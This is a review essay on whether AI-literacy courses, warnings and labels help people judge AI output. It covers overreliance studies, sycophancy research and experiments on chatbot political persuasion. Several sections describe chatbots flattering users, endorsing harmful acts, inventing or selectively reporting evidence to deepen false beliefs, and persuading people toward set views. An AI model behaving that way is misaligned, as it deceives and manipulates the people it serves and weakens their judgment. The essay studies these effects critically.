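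### Why higher confidence is not calibration

The limited evidence suggests that courses raise people's confidence in themselves more reliably than their trust in AI. Self-rated knowledge and confidence rose at the Australian schools and Lehigh. The Australian pupils' view of AI's effect on society did not change significantly, and neither did trust in AI in France. Neither the Australian nor the Lehigh study had a control group, and learners often give organizers the answers they seem to want. But that tendency should also have raised the pupils' ratings of AI's benefits, so the lack of significant change there is more believable. The critics' charge therefore does not fit these studies well. A fairer concern is that people leave the courses confident in their own judgment before anyone has tested it.

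Whether a rise in students' confidence is harmful depends on how good their judgment is. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, explains that a person's confidence is well calibrated if she is right about 70% of the time when she says she is 70% sure. Raising her confidence can make her calibration better or worse. Suppose two Lehigh students both rate their ability to detect hallucinations at 3 before the course and 4 after it. If one catches nine invented references out of ten and the other catches three, the first was underconfident and is now better calibrated, while the second has become more overconfident.

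Overconfidence can also make people rely on AI too little. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. He also reviews a survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which people who trusted AI more reported putting less critical thought into their work with it, while people with more confidence in their own abilities reported putting in more. So a course that raises self-confidence could make a skilled editor check AI's work more carefully, but make a bad one change sentences that were already fine.

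Higher trust isn't calibration either, since even well-placed trust in a chatbot doesn't tell anyone which of its answers are wrong.

The Lehigh course could have measured calibration with little extra work. On the last day, students could have predicted how many of 20 references they would correctly identify as real or invented, then sorted them. Their scores would show whether they could detect hallucinations, and the gap between score and prediction would show whether their confidence was justified. Giving the same students the test in the first week too, with different references, would show how much of the 1.20-point gain was skill.

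## Whether teaching about errors makes people reject wrong answers

Studies that taught people about AI's mistakes and then gave them partly wrong AI output have had conflicting results. In some experiments, a short text led people to accept fewer wrong answers. In one, it mainly led students to reject right answers, and in another, an instruction to stay skeptical changed almost nothing. A longer workshop with practice produced clearer gains, but pupils improved more at questioning a chatbot than at spotting its errors.

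### A four-minute text in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school seniors to read one of two texts about ChatGPT. The control group spent about a minute reading an introduction to what ChatGPT is and what it does well. The taught group read the same introduction, then read how ChatGPT predicts one word after another, how to write prompts, and how the chatbot can fail at simple math and logic, make up references, and sound confident when it is wrong. They also saw screenshots of real mistakes, including one in which ChatGPT described an Estonian statesman as an Olympic wrestler. Their reading took a little over four minutes in total.

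All the students then got eight puzzles from a math contest for seventh and eighth graders, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer. Puppart and Aru had chosen the puzzles so that four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, students either used ChatGPT's answer or picked from four other options.

| | Taught group (19 students) | Control group (17 students) | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
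|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7 points (−27 to +13) |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% | +18 points (+2 to +33) |

The intervals, calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Puppart and Aru report, show which true differences fit the data reasonably well. The paper's title comes from the result in the first row, but that result is weak evidence that the text had no effect. The text may have cut the acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 points, which would be about half, or raised it by as much as 13. If the true difference were the seven points observed, Puppart and Aru would have needed roughly 260 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They call for larger studies and expect them to find only a modest effect, but their own data are also consistent with a large one.

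The evidence for the second row is stronger because its interval excludes zero, though only narrowly. Students who were taught about errors rejected about one and a half of the four correct answers on average, while the control group rejected fewer than one.

Calculated from group averages, discrimination between right and wrong answers (d') was about 0.73 in the control group and 0.37 in the taught group. The threshold c was about −0.5 in the control group and −0.15 in the taught group, so the taught students were less ready to accept answers, whether right or wrong. These figures are only illustrative, because averaging over different people can distort d', and with so few students the drop could easily be chance.

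Puppart and Aru considered whether the text had simply put students off ChatGPT, since earlier research had found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. They rejected this explanation because a general aversion should have reduced overreliance too. But overreliance did fall by seven points in their sample, and the interval is consistent with a much larger fall, so a general aversion remains possible.

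Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers (a correlation of −.41) but also rejected more right ones (.35). Puppart and Aru read the first result as a sign that slow thinking protects people, but on these puzzles taking longer was associated with doubting answers in general. The text didn't make students slower, as both groups took about a minute and a half per decision.

#### Why rejecting a wrong answer was not enough

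Some of ChatGPT's errors were visible to anyone who read its working. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, it calculated that one object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. In a puzzle about four people aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, it said one of them was 6, and 21 students accepted that. The taught students had read the tip to ask ChatGPT for its reasoning, but here the reasoning was already on the screen and they needed the habit of reading it.

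Students who rejected a wrong answer found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Students who rejected a right answer could not choose it afterward, even if they solved the puzzle correctly, because Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options to stop students from skipping straight to the puzzle.

These rules penalize skepticism. If both groups did equally well after rejecting wrong answers, the taught students would have solved about 3.2 of the eight puzzles and the control group about 3.8. Someone who accepted every answer would have solved four. Skeptics would have done worse even though half the advice was wrong, because they had so little to replace the rejected answers with.

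It is also unclear how much the text taught students about errors. Students who read it felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not much better informed about its limits and risks (2.95 against 2.77 on a four-point scale), which the text covered at length. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may have already known about the limits. If so, reminding them that ChatGPT makes mistakes could have made those mistakes more vivid without helping students find them.

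They also left out five students who read the longer text in under 30 seconds. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring the effect of reading the text, but only the taught group could lose members this way, so the two groups may have ended up less alike than random assignment made them. It also leaves out students who skim, and a school that hands out such a text will have some of them.

### A two-hour workshop in France

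The French workshop changed how pupils used a chatbot, though it hardly changed what they said about trusting AI. Clerc and colleagues built much of it around practice. Pupils first discussed common faults in chatbot answers as a class. Then, in small groups, they received a goal and a starting prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. The topics differed from those in the later test.

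Two days later, pupils worked alone on six science problems with a live chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts were complete, and the other three lacked information the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce vague or partial answers. Nobody told the pupils that some prompts were incomplete. The results cover 116 pupils, 76 of whom had attended the workshop.

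| | Workshop | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% | .022 |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% | .385 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | < .001 |
| Discrimination between complete and incomplete prompts (d') | 0.53 | 0.28 | .150 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 | .040 |

The clearest change is that taught pupils asked follow-up questions about twice as often when their first prompt had been poor. This is a good habit because asking another question about a good answer takes only a minute and, unlike rejecting it, doesn't leave the pupil without the answer.

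The drop in accepted prompts is harder to interpret. Taught pupils accepted 15 points fewer incomplete prompts and only five points fewer complete ones, as we would expect if their judgment had improved. But the gain in d' was not statistically reliable, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. Clerc and colleagues think the workshop did more to make pupils act on their doubts than to help them recognize bad prompts. Rejections rose mostly for bad prompts in France and mostly for right answers in Estonia, but the two results differ less than they seem to, because we can't be confident that discrimination changed in either study.

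Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct when it came from a complete prompt, and this difference was larger in the workshop group, which suggests that these pupils were better at judging answers as well as prompts. To protect pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, so they couldn't compare each pupil's judgment with the answer the pupil saw, although they had checked beforehand that incomplete prompts led to poor answers.

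#### The cost of rejecting a good prompt

In the control group, pupils' final answers averaged 4.3 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt with their own wording than when they kept it. Workshop pupils did 1.6 points better when they replaced one. Untrained pupils who distrust a good prompt tend to drop the details that made it good. The workshop gave pupils some idea of what to keep, so doubting a prompt did less harm to their answers. The Estonian students had no comparable skill to use when they rejected ChatGPT's answers.

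The study may overstate the workshop's effect for several reasons. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, and didn't measure pupils' science ability beforehand. They also excluded 27 workshop pupils (roughly a quarter) who missed the test at the end of the school year. If those pupils were less motivated, the remaining workshop group would have done better than the control group even without any teaching. The results also omit another 19 pupils, who didn't finish all six problems.

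Clerc and colleagues also exclude much of what an AI literacy course might cover, including detecting sycophancy, deciding when not to use AI, and checking facts against other sources. Leaving out sycophancy matters for the main result because a follow-up question can improve a vague answer but can also lead a sycophantic chatbot to abandon a correct one.

### An instruction to stay skeptical

A course might only tell people to be careful. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested that instruction on 131 people in Germany and online. Some participants judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-made fakes, and others sorted abstract shapes into two types by rules they had tried to learn. Everyone first did the task alone, then did it again at least a day later with advice they believed came from an AI.

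Peters and Scharlau varied the accuracy of the AI's advice. It was right about 80% of the time overall, starting at about 90%, falling in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, then returning to 90%. Beforehand, half the participants read that the AI was very good at the task, that some errors might still occur, and that they should use its classifications. The other half read much the same description, but were also told that human intuition is a useful indicator of errors, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

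The cautious group did very slightly worse than the neutral group. Peters and Scharlau used d' to measure how well people sorted the images themselves, not how well they told right advice from wrong. With the AI's help, d' rose by 0.89 in the neutral group and by 0.85 in the cautious group. Cautious participants gained a little less from right advice (1.4 against 1.5). They perhaps also lost a little less from wrong advice (0.64 against 0.68), but that difference was less reliable and could well be due to chance.

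"Worsened" is a strong word for this result. The cautious group agreed with the advice 76.8% of the time and the other group 77.8%, and a statistical comparison favored "no difference" by about 14 to 1. The results also varied across the four versions of the experiment. The instruction appeared to help in the laboratory version of the shapes task but to hurt in the online version.

The two sets of instructions were fairly similar, since both groups had heard that the AI could be wrong and both were told to use it. A blunter warning might have had a larger effect, but it would probably have made people reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice, because nothing in the instructions helped them recognize which images the AI had got wrong. On-screen disclaimers have much the same problem. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer and two other interventions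 on 400 people, who relied less on wrong advice but generally didn't rely on AI more appropriately.

### Programmers who already know about AI

People who already know more also seem to reject more AI output. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) ran an online experiment in which programmers received advice from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They published their plan first, and the business information systems journal BISE accepted it in January 2025, before they collected any data, according to the journal's *Registered Reports*. This makes it harder to adjust hypotheses to fit the results.

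*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* describes a planned study in which American participants would write Python code for three tasks. After each task, they would see Copilot's code, have a chance to revise their own, and learn how well both versions had performed. For half the participants, Copilot's advice on the second task would be bad. In a typical case, the task is to remove incomplete rows from a table of job listings, and Copilot's code refers to columns that don't exist, because Copilot has no access to the data file and has guessed their names.

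A programmer could catch this error by comparing Copilot's code with a picture of the data. If she knows that Copilot can't see the file, she has a specific reason to make that comparison. Knowing about limits like this one, she can check the code where they matter and use the rest with more confidence.

Leffrang and colleagues predicted that programmers with more AI literacy would come close to calibrated reliance. These programmers would take less of the bad advice on the second task, then be more willing than others to take good advice on the third, because they would understand that one error had a particular cause. The study found that AI-literate programmers took less advice, "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively", and its conclusions mention both beneficial and detrimental mistrust. These programmers seem to have been somewhat better at telling good advice from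 bad, but also more reluctant to accept advice in general. Whether that helps on balance depends on how often Copilot is right.

The researchers measured how AI-literate the programmers already were rather than teaching them about AI, and people who know more about AI may also be better programmers with less need for advice. The researchers planned to measure coding skill to allow for this, but such adjustments are never complete. An earlier study of doctors has the same limitation. According to Puppart and Aru's summary, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The difference could reflect knowledge of AI or years of experience in choosing treatments, and it doesn't show who chose better.

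### Short lessons that did seem to work

Other researchers have had more success with brief teaching. Puppart and Aru report that in an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text much like the Estonian one reduced both overreliance and underreliance among university students. If so, the text helped students tell right answers from wrong ones, instead of only making them more or less willing to accept the AI's answers.

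In their summary, Puppart and Aru describe both overreliance and underreliance as responses to incorrect recommendations, but people can only underrely on a correct one. They also say disclaimers reduced both errors, a more favorable account than Bo, Wan and Anderson give of their own results. The Estonian experiment is in tension with Morrill and Noetel's, but its wide interval for wrong answers is compatible with a real benefit like the one they found.

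Chiang and Yin's work suggests that some short lessons might succeed because they teach people particular conditions in which to doubt an AI. In a 2021 experiment, they gave people a short text cautioning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from, and people then accepted less wrong advice. In 2022, they tested AI literacy tutorials, which helped people rely less on the AI when they could outperform it themselves. The first lesson concerns cases in which the AI is weak, and the second concerns people who can do better without it. A user who knows these conditions can reject advice when they apply and still accept it otherwise.

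A lesson can also make people rely on AI more when they should. Pinski and colleagues (2023) had some participants read about how AI works before choosing which decisions to hand over to it. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* reports the result as a 14.1-point rise in the delegation rate. The AI improved participants' performance on average, so handing over more was probably sensible. The same people said they were less likely to use AI in the future, so a survey of their intentions alone would have suggested that the lesson made them warier, even though they delegated more.

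Leffrang and colleagues object that Pinski's experiment gives little sign of bad advice, so it favors lessons that lead people to delegate more to the AI, just as a test with many AI errors favors people who are skeptical of the AI.

### Twenty hours of training for doctors

In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors. This seems to count against the idea that short lessons fail because they are short.

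But everyone in the trial had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly, or far worse. The trial shows only that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice.

A lower score also doesn't prove that the doctors accepted too much advice. Good advice helps doctors with cases they couldn't solve alone. When the advice on such a case is wrong, even a doctor who rejects it has only her own knowledge to rely on. The discerning learner in the earlier worked example likewise scores much lower with a less accurate AI, although her judgment is the same. To separate poor judgment from lost help, researchers would need to know how the same doctors do without advice.

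### Why the results differ

The three experiments with the most detailed results on the effects of a lesson or instruction differ in nearly every way that could matter.

| | Puppart and Aru | Clerc and colleagues | Peters and Scharlau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Text, about 4 minutes | Workshop, 2 hours | A few sentences of instructions |
| Practice with AI output | None | Yes, on other topics | None |
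| Test | Math puzzles with a fixed ChatGPT answer | Science problems with a live chatbot | Sorting images with simulated AI advice |
| How much was wrong | Half the answers | Half the suggested prompts | About a fifth of the advice |
| Delay before the test | None | Two days | None |
| Random assignment | Individual students | No, whole classes by timetable | Individual participants |
| Main change | More right answers rejected | More follow-up questions, fewer incomplete prompts accepted | Almost none |

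The workshop did best and was the only one of the three with practice, but it was also about 30 times as long as the Estonian text, so its length could explain the difference just as well as the practice. The French test also resembled the lesson, since pupils had practiced judging and revising prompts and then had to do the same on new topics. The Estonian students had read about prompts and then took a test in which they couldn't write any.

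The results probably depended a great deal on what people could do when they doubted an answer. A French pupil who suspected a poor answer could ask the chatbot again, while an Estonian student could only reject the answer and solve the puzzle herself, which she usually couldn't do. Two of the three tips in the Estonian text were to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and to ask for its reasoning, and neither was possible with a screenshot. Outside an experiment, people using a chatbot can usually ask again or look something up, so the Estonian result may overstate the harm such a text would do at home or in school.

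The kind of warning may matter too. Peters and Scharlau told people that errors were possible, and Chiang and Yin told them when errors were likely. The Estonian text falls between the two. It named math and logic as weak spots, but every puzzle in the test involved math or logic, so the warning gave students as much reason to doubt the four right answers as the four wrong ones. The text might have worked better on a mixture of puzzles and other tasks, such as translation, where knowing ChatGPT's weak spots would have helped students decide which answers to check.

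The Estonian students didn't know how much of the advice was wrong, so that share can't directly explain their behavior. It does affect how harmful the behavior looks, because the taught students' extra rejections would have hurt them more with a current model that got most such puzzles right. The Estonian text also described weaknesses that a newer model may no longer have, so its warning about simple math could be a poor guide even for students who applied it carefully.

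Any of these results could be due to chance. The Estonian groups were so small that a repeat of the experiment could easily find a clear drop in accepted wrong answers, or none. To find out whether a workshop works better than a text, researchers could randomly assign several hundred pupils from the same schools to a text, a workshop with the same content plus practice, or an unrelated lesson, and give all of them both kinds of test. A fourth group that spent two hours reading and discussing examples without practice would show whether time alone makes the difference.

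Delay may matter as much as any of these. The Estonian students took the test minutes after reading that ChatGPT makes mistakes, when their suspicion was probably strongest. The French pupils kept some of their new habits for two days. A school that teaches AI literacy in September needs pupils to use it on an essay in May, when they may remember that chatbots get things wrong but not how to check an answer.

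## Whether warnings protect people from sycophancy and persuasion

Warnings seem to help people more against a chatbot that argues with their views than against one that flatters them. In one pair of experiments, a short warning cut the effect of a chatbot's political arguments by about half. In another experiment, a label about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in a chatbot, but people who saw the label were about as sure as those who didn't that they were right in their own quarrels. Neither result shows that warnings improve judgment, because the researchers didn't compare responses to good and bad advice.

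### Why sycophancy is harder to teach against than factual error

An invented reference may contain something that makes a student suspicious, such as an unfamiliar journal, and she can then look it up. Sycophantic output rarely looks odd to her because it repeats what she already thinks. A wrong answer that matches her opinion seems about as believable to her as a right one, so her discrimination (in signal detection theory, her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) is weakest when she and the chatbot make the same mistake.

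Users often can't look up the right answer either, as when a woman who skipped her cousin's wedding asks a chatbot whether that was fair. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls it "social sycophancy" when a model approves of the user's actions or self-image. This can happen even when the model disagrees with the user. For example, the woman might write that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot might reply that she did what was right for her.

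Many experiments on reliance miss sycophantic agreement because they score only cases in which the person and the AI start with different answers.

People are also bad at noticing sycophancy. In a study of 24 people by Bo et al. (2025), most could not detect excessive sycophancy in a chatbot that was helping them solve problems, and they kept their misconceptions. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). Students taught to watch for bias might therefore distrust a chatbot that disagrees with them and trust one that flatters them.

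### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues tested how common social sycophancy is by putting 11,587 queries to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Some queries came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human rate for these posts was zero because of how they were chosen, and a frank adviser might sometimes disagree with Reddit too. It is harder to excuse the models for endorsing 47% of statements about harmful acts, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

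The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had blamed them, and read a reply that either took their side or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves as more in the right by about one point on a seven-point scale, a 25% increase. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When people wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologized or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery.

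People rated the flattering responses higher in quality, trusted the model 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to want to return to it.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism lowering people's opinion of their own behavior, rather than flattery raising it. Nobody knew who was really at fault in the live conversations, so some people who saw no need to apologize may have been right.

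Cheng and colleagues showed people AI-written replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those who thought an AI wrote the replies trusted them less but were swayed just as much. Cheng and colleagues still suggest that AI literacy programs could help by pointing out sycophancy. Most courses barely mention sycophancy, so the evidence on warnings comes mainly from labels and short lessons that researchers designed.

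### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to talk about a real quarrel with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Some people saw no label. The rest saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. One version identified the chatbot only as an AI. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A third version also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

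The plain AI banner made no detectable difference to anything. The table compares the other two with no label, in standard deviations. (This measure, Cohen's d, is different from the d' of signal detection theory.)

| Outcome | Label about sycophancy | Same label plus its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective the chatbot seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
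| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right (95% interval) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict (95% interval) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The labels' effects on how people see the chatbot and on how much it influences them differ less clearly than Ibrahim and colleagues conclude. They conclude that labels change only the first, because the changes in the first four rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not. But the fuller label lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and the belief in being right by 0.09, nearly the same amount. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The intervals for the belief in being right reach 0.19 and 0.20, so by that rule the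 result is inconclusive.

Even on the most hopeful reading, the labels left most of the influence in place. Ibrahim and colleagues measured people's belief that they were right in the same way as Cheng and colleagues, whose figures imply that the flattering chatbot raised this belief by roughly 0.6 standard deviations compared with the critical one. The labels lowered it by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is about a seventh of that increase, and probably by no more than a third.

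Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that labels may fail because flattery works through feelings, while a label works on deliberate judgment. People who saw the labels felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who didn't, and earlier research found that flattery from other people works even on those who see through it. A general warning may also fail because readers assume it applies to somebody else. The researchers also suggest that a label gives people a false sense of understanding the system, which makes them rely on it more. They cite Puppart and Aru's Estonian experiment, but it is weak support because the students who received teaching accepted less of ChatGPT's advice than the control group did.

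Warning labels may do no better in political discussions. Marvel and Ju (2026) tested them there in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot produced.

### Why even a perfect reasoner can be misled

Careless reading could explain these results. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether knowing about sycophancy would protect someone who reasons perfectly. The paper was motivated by real cases in which people became sure of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Two of them, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their false beliefs continued to grow.

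The researchers built a mathematical model of a conversation about a question with two possible answers, for example whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous. In truth it is safe. The user starts out 50% sure of each answer and is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random according to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
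2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence, such as news stories. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, it is sycophantic and gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
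4. The user updates her belief and the next round begins.

The updating rule is:

new belief in an answer ∝ probability of this report if the answer is true × old belief in the answer

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the two beliefs are then scaled to add up to 100%. The probability of a report depends on what the user thinks the chatbot is doing. If she assumes it is impartial, she expects a report of danger with 60% probability if the vaccine is dangerous and 40% if it is safe, so each such report multiplies her odds that the vaccine is dangerous by 1.5. One report takes her belief that it is dangerous from 50% to 60%, a second to 69% and a third to 77%. Once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, which is false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral.

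The problem comes from the loop between the first and third steps. If she leans toward believing there is a danger, she voices that opinion more often, the sycophantic chatbot supports it, and she leans further. The chatbot doesn't favor either answer, and the loop could just as easily make her more confident in the truth.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table shows how often the user became 99% sure of the false answer, which almost never happened with a fully impartial chatbot.

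| | User assumes the chatbot is impartial | User knows it may be sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot can invent evidence | Rises with π to 50%, and is clearly higher even at π = 0.1 | Much lower, but clearly raised for π from 0.1 to 0.5, and falls from 0.6 upward |
| Chatbot reports only true evidence | Lower than with invented evidence, but still clearly raised at π = 0.1 | Low, but clearly raised from π = 0.2 upward |

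A chatbot that never states a falsehood can still mislead a user by choosing which truths to report. If it has two pieces of evidence to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one points the wrong way. An impartial chatbot would report misleading evidence 40% of the time, but a fully sycophantic one would report it 64% of the time whenever the user voices the false opinion. Once the user is nearly sure of that opinion, most of the true facts they hear from it support the opinion.

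The informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports, but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She first treats every value of π as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about the vaccine and π together. If the reports match her stated opinions suspiciously often, she discounts them. She quickly detects a very sycophantic chatbot, but a moderately sycophantic one can seem honest for long enough to mislead her. Selective reporting of true facts is harder to detect than invention, so the truthful chatbot misled informed users more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known result in economics, in which a prosecutor can win more convictions by choosing what evidence to produce, even when the judge knows the strategy.

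The risk to the informed user is small, though. As long as her picture of the chatbot's strategy is correct, a general theorem about probability, Ville's inequality, limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer to 1 in 99, averaged over all the values of π she considered possible. This limit doesn't apply to the user who assumes impartiality, because her picture is wrong. In the model, then, informing people removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues call informing people valuable, but they point out that even a tiny rate of false beliefs matters when a billion people use chatbots.

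Real people reason less well than this user, and the experiments with labels suggest that they discount flattery much less than she does. In other ways, however, the model puts her at a disadvantage. The chatbot is her only source of information, so she can't ask a doctor. She also has to state an opinion in every round, which gives a sycophantic chatbot something to agree with.

### Teaching people to ask differently

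A course can teach people to ask AI questions instead of stating what they believe. *Ask don't tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, found that rephrasing a user's statements as questions reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. For example, a tenant who wrongly believes his lease requires one month's notice would do better to ask how much notice it requires than to say he is fairly sure it is one month.

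Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to teach similar habits to 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items for surviving an imagined emergency, discussed the problem with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before and twice after a short training session. Everyone watched a video that introduced AI and mentioned sycophancy. The control group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other group learned more about sycophancy and five ways to counter it, including leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, asking for criticism, and asking for evidence.

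After the sycophancy training, the chatbot copied people's mistakes less exactly. The odds of it putting a wrong item where the user had put it were 74% lower than in the control group. However, its advice included wrong items about as often as before, but in different positions, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Those rankings tended to be worse when the advice contained more of the person's errors.

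The study is too small and indirect to show that such training is useless. Both groups heard about sycophancy, so the study can't show what awareness alone does. The trained group also started with more mirroring, so some of the drop could be a return to normal. The mirroring may not have been flattery either, since Koyuturk and colleagues point out that a language model can repeat an item simply because it is already in the conversation. A user who wants an independent opinion has the same problem either way, and the obvious remedy is to get the chatbot's ranking before showing it one's own.

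An independent answer is harder to get about a quarrel, because the chatbot relies on the user's description of it. In *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students* (Sparks, 2026), an article for teachers, Cinoo Lee, a researcher on the *Science* experiments, notes that the AI gets only the user's side. She and her colleagues recommend that students ask the chatbot to take the other person's perspective, and that classes discuss when not to use AI for social or moral decisions. This is sensible advice, although a chatbot can only guess at the other person's view from the user's account.

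### A warning that halved political persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026) report more encouraging results in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. People gave their views on a political topic before and after talking to a chatbot that the researchers had told to change those views. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. The chatbot argued against each person's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle of the scale.

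Some people read a short warning before talking with a chatbot. It explained that chatbots can make honest mistakes, but that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that chatbots may give selective information, "emphasizing one side of an issue". People who read it changed their views 48.1% less than people who didn't (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, which made no significant difference.

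On a 100-point scale, the warning reduced the change in people's views by about 2.1 points. People without a warning moved an average of 8.4 points, so the reduction was closer to a quarter than to half. The quarter is approximate because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The "half" figure depends on averaging percentages across topics, some of which had little persuasion to reduce. The warning also came right before the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether it would work a month after a class.

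Trust in generative AI overall fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically from political persuasion, without making them distrust AI in general.

### Inoculation and a game about training a model

Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961, offers a reason why a warning might work. It compares persuasion to a disease and predicts that people resist an argument better if they have already met a weakened version and seen how to answer it. Komissarov (2026) applies this theory to AI literacy in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*. He argues that letting students be fooled by a hallucination protects them more than telling them about hallucinations, and that learners need a period of disappointment with AI before they can judge when to trust it.

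This is plausible, but Komissarov's evidence is informal observation of his own courses, and he describes the theory as untested for AI. A student who reaches the disappointed stage might also stay there. A flattering chatbot also differs from a propagandist because it agrees with whatever the student already thinks, so students have no fixed message to practice answering.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test. One group spent about 15 minutes playing LLMimic, a game in which they took the role of a language model in training. They predicted words, imitated sample answers (including persuasive messages), and learned to prefer the replies that people rate highly. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked with a persuasive chatbot, which asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them for no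 good cause, or steered them toward a featured hotel.

Players had 42% lower odds of giving in, though the interval runs from about 4% to 65%. The drop in the share of people giving in is smaller than the drop in odds. If half the control group had given in, about 37% of players would have. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, and neither trust nor self-rated AI literacy explained the effect. Participants knew the money was imaginary.

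### Why the results differ

In the political experiments and the game, people could keep their own opinion or money by ignoring the chatbot. Many were inclined to do that anyway, and a warning gave them a reason to. Someone who ignores a sycophantic chatbot keeps her original view of the quarrel, which may already be that she was right. The label gave her a reason to distrust the chatbot but not to question that view, which she would have to do to improve on it.

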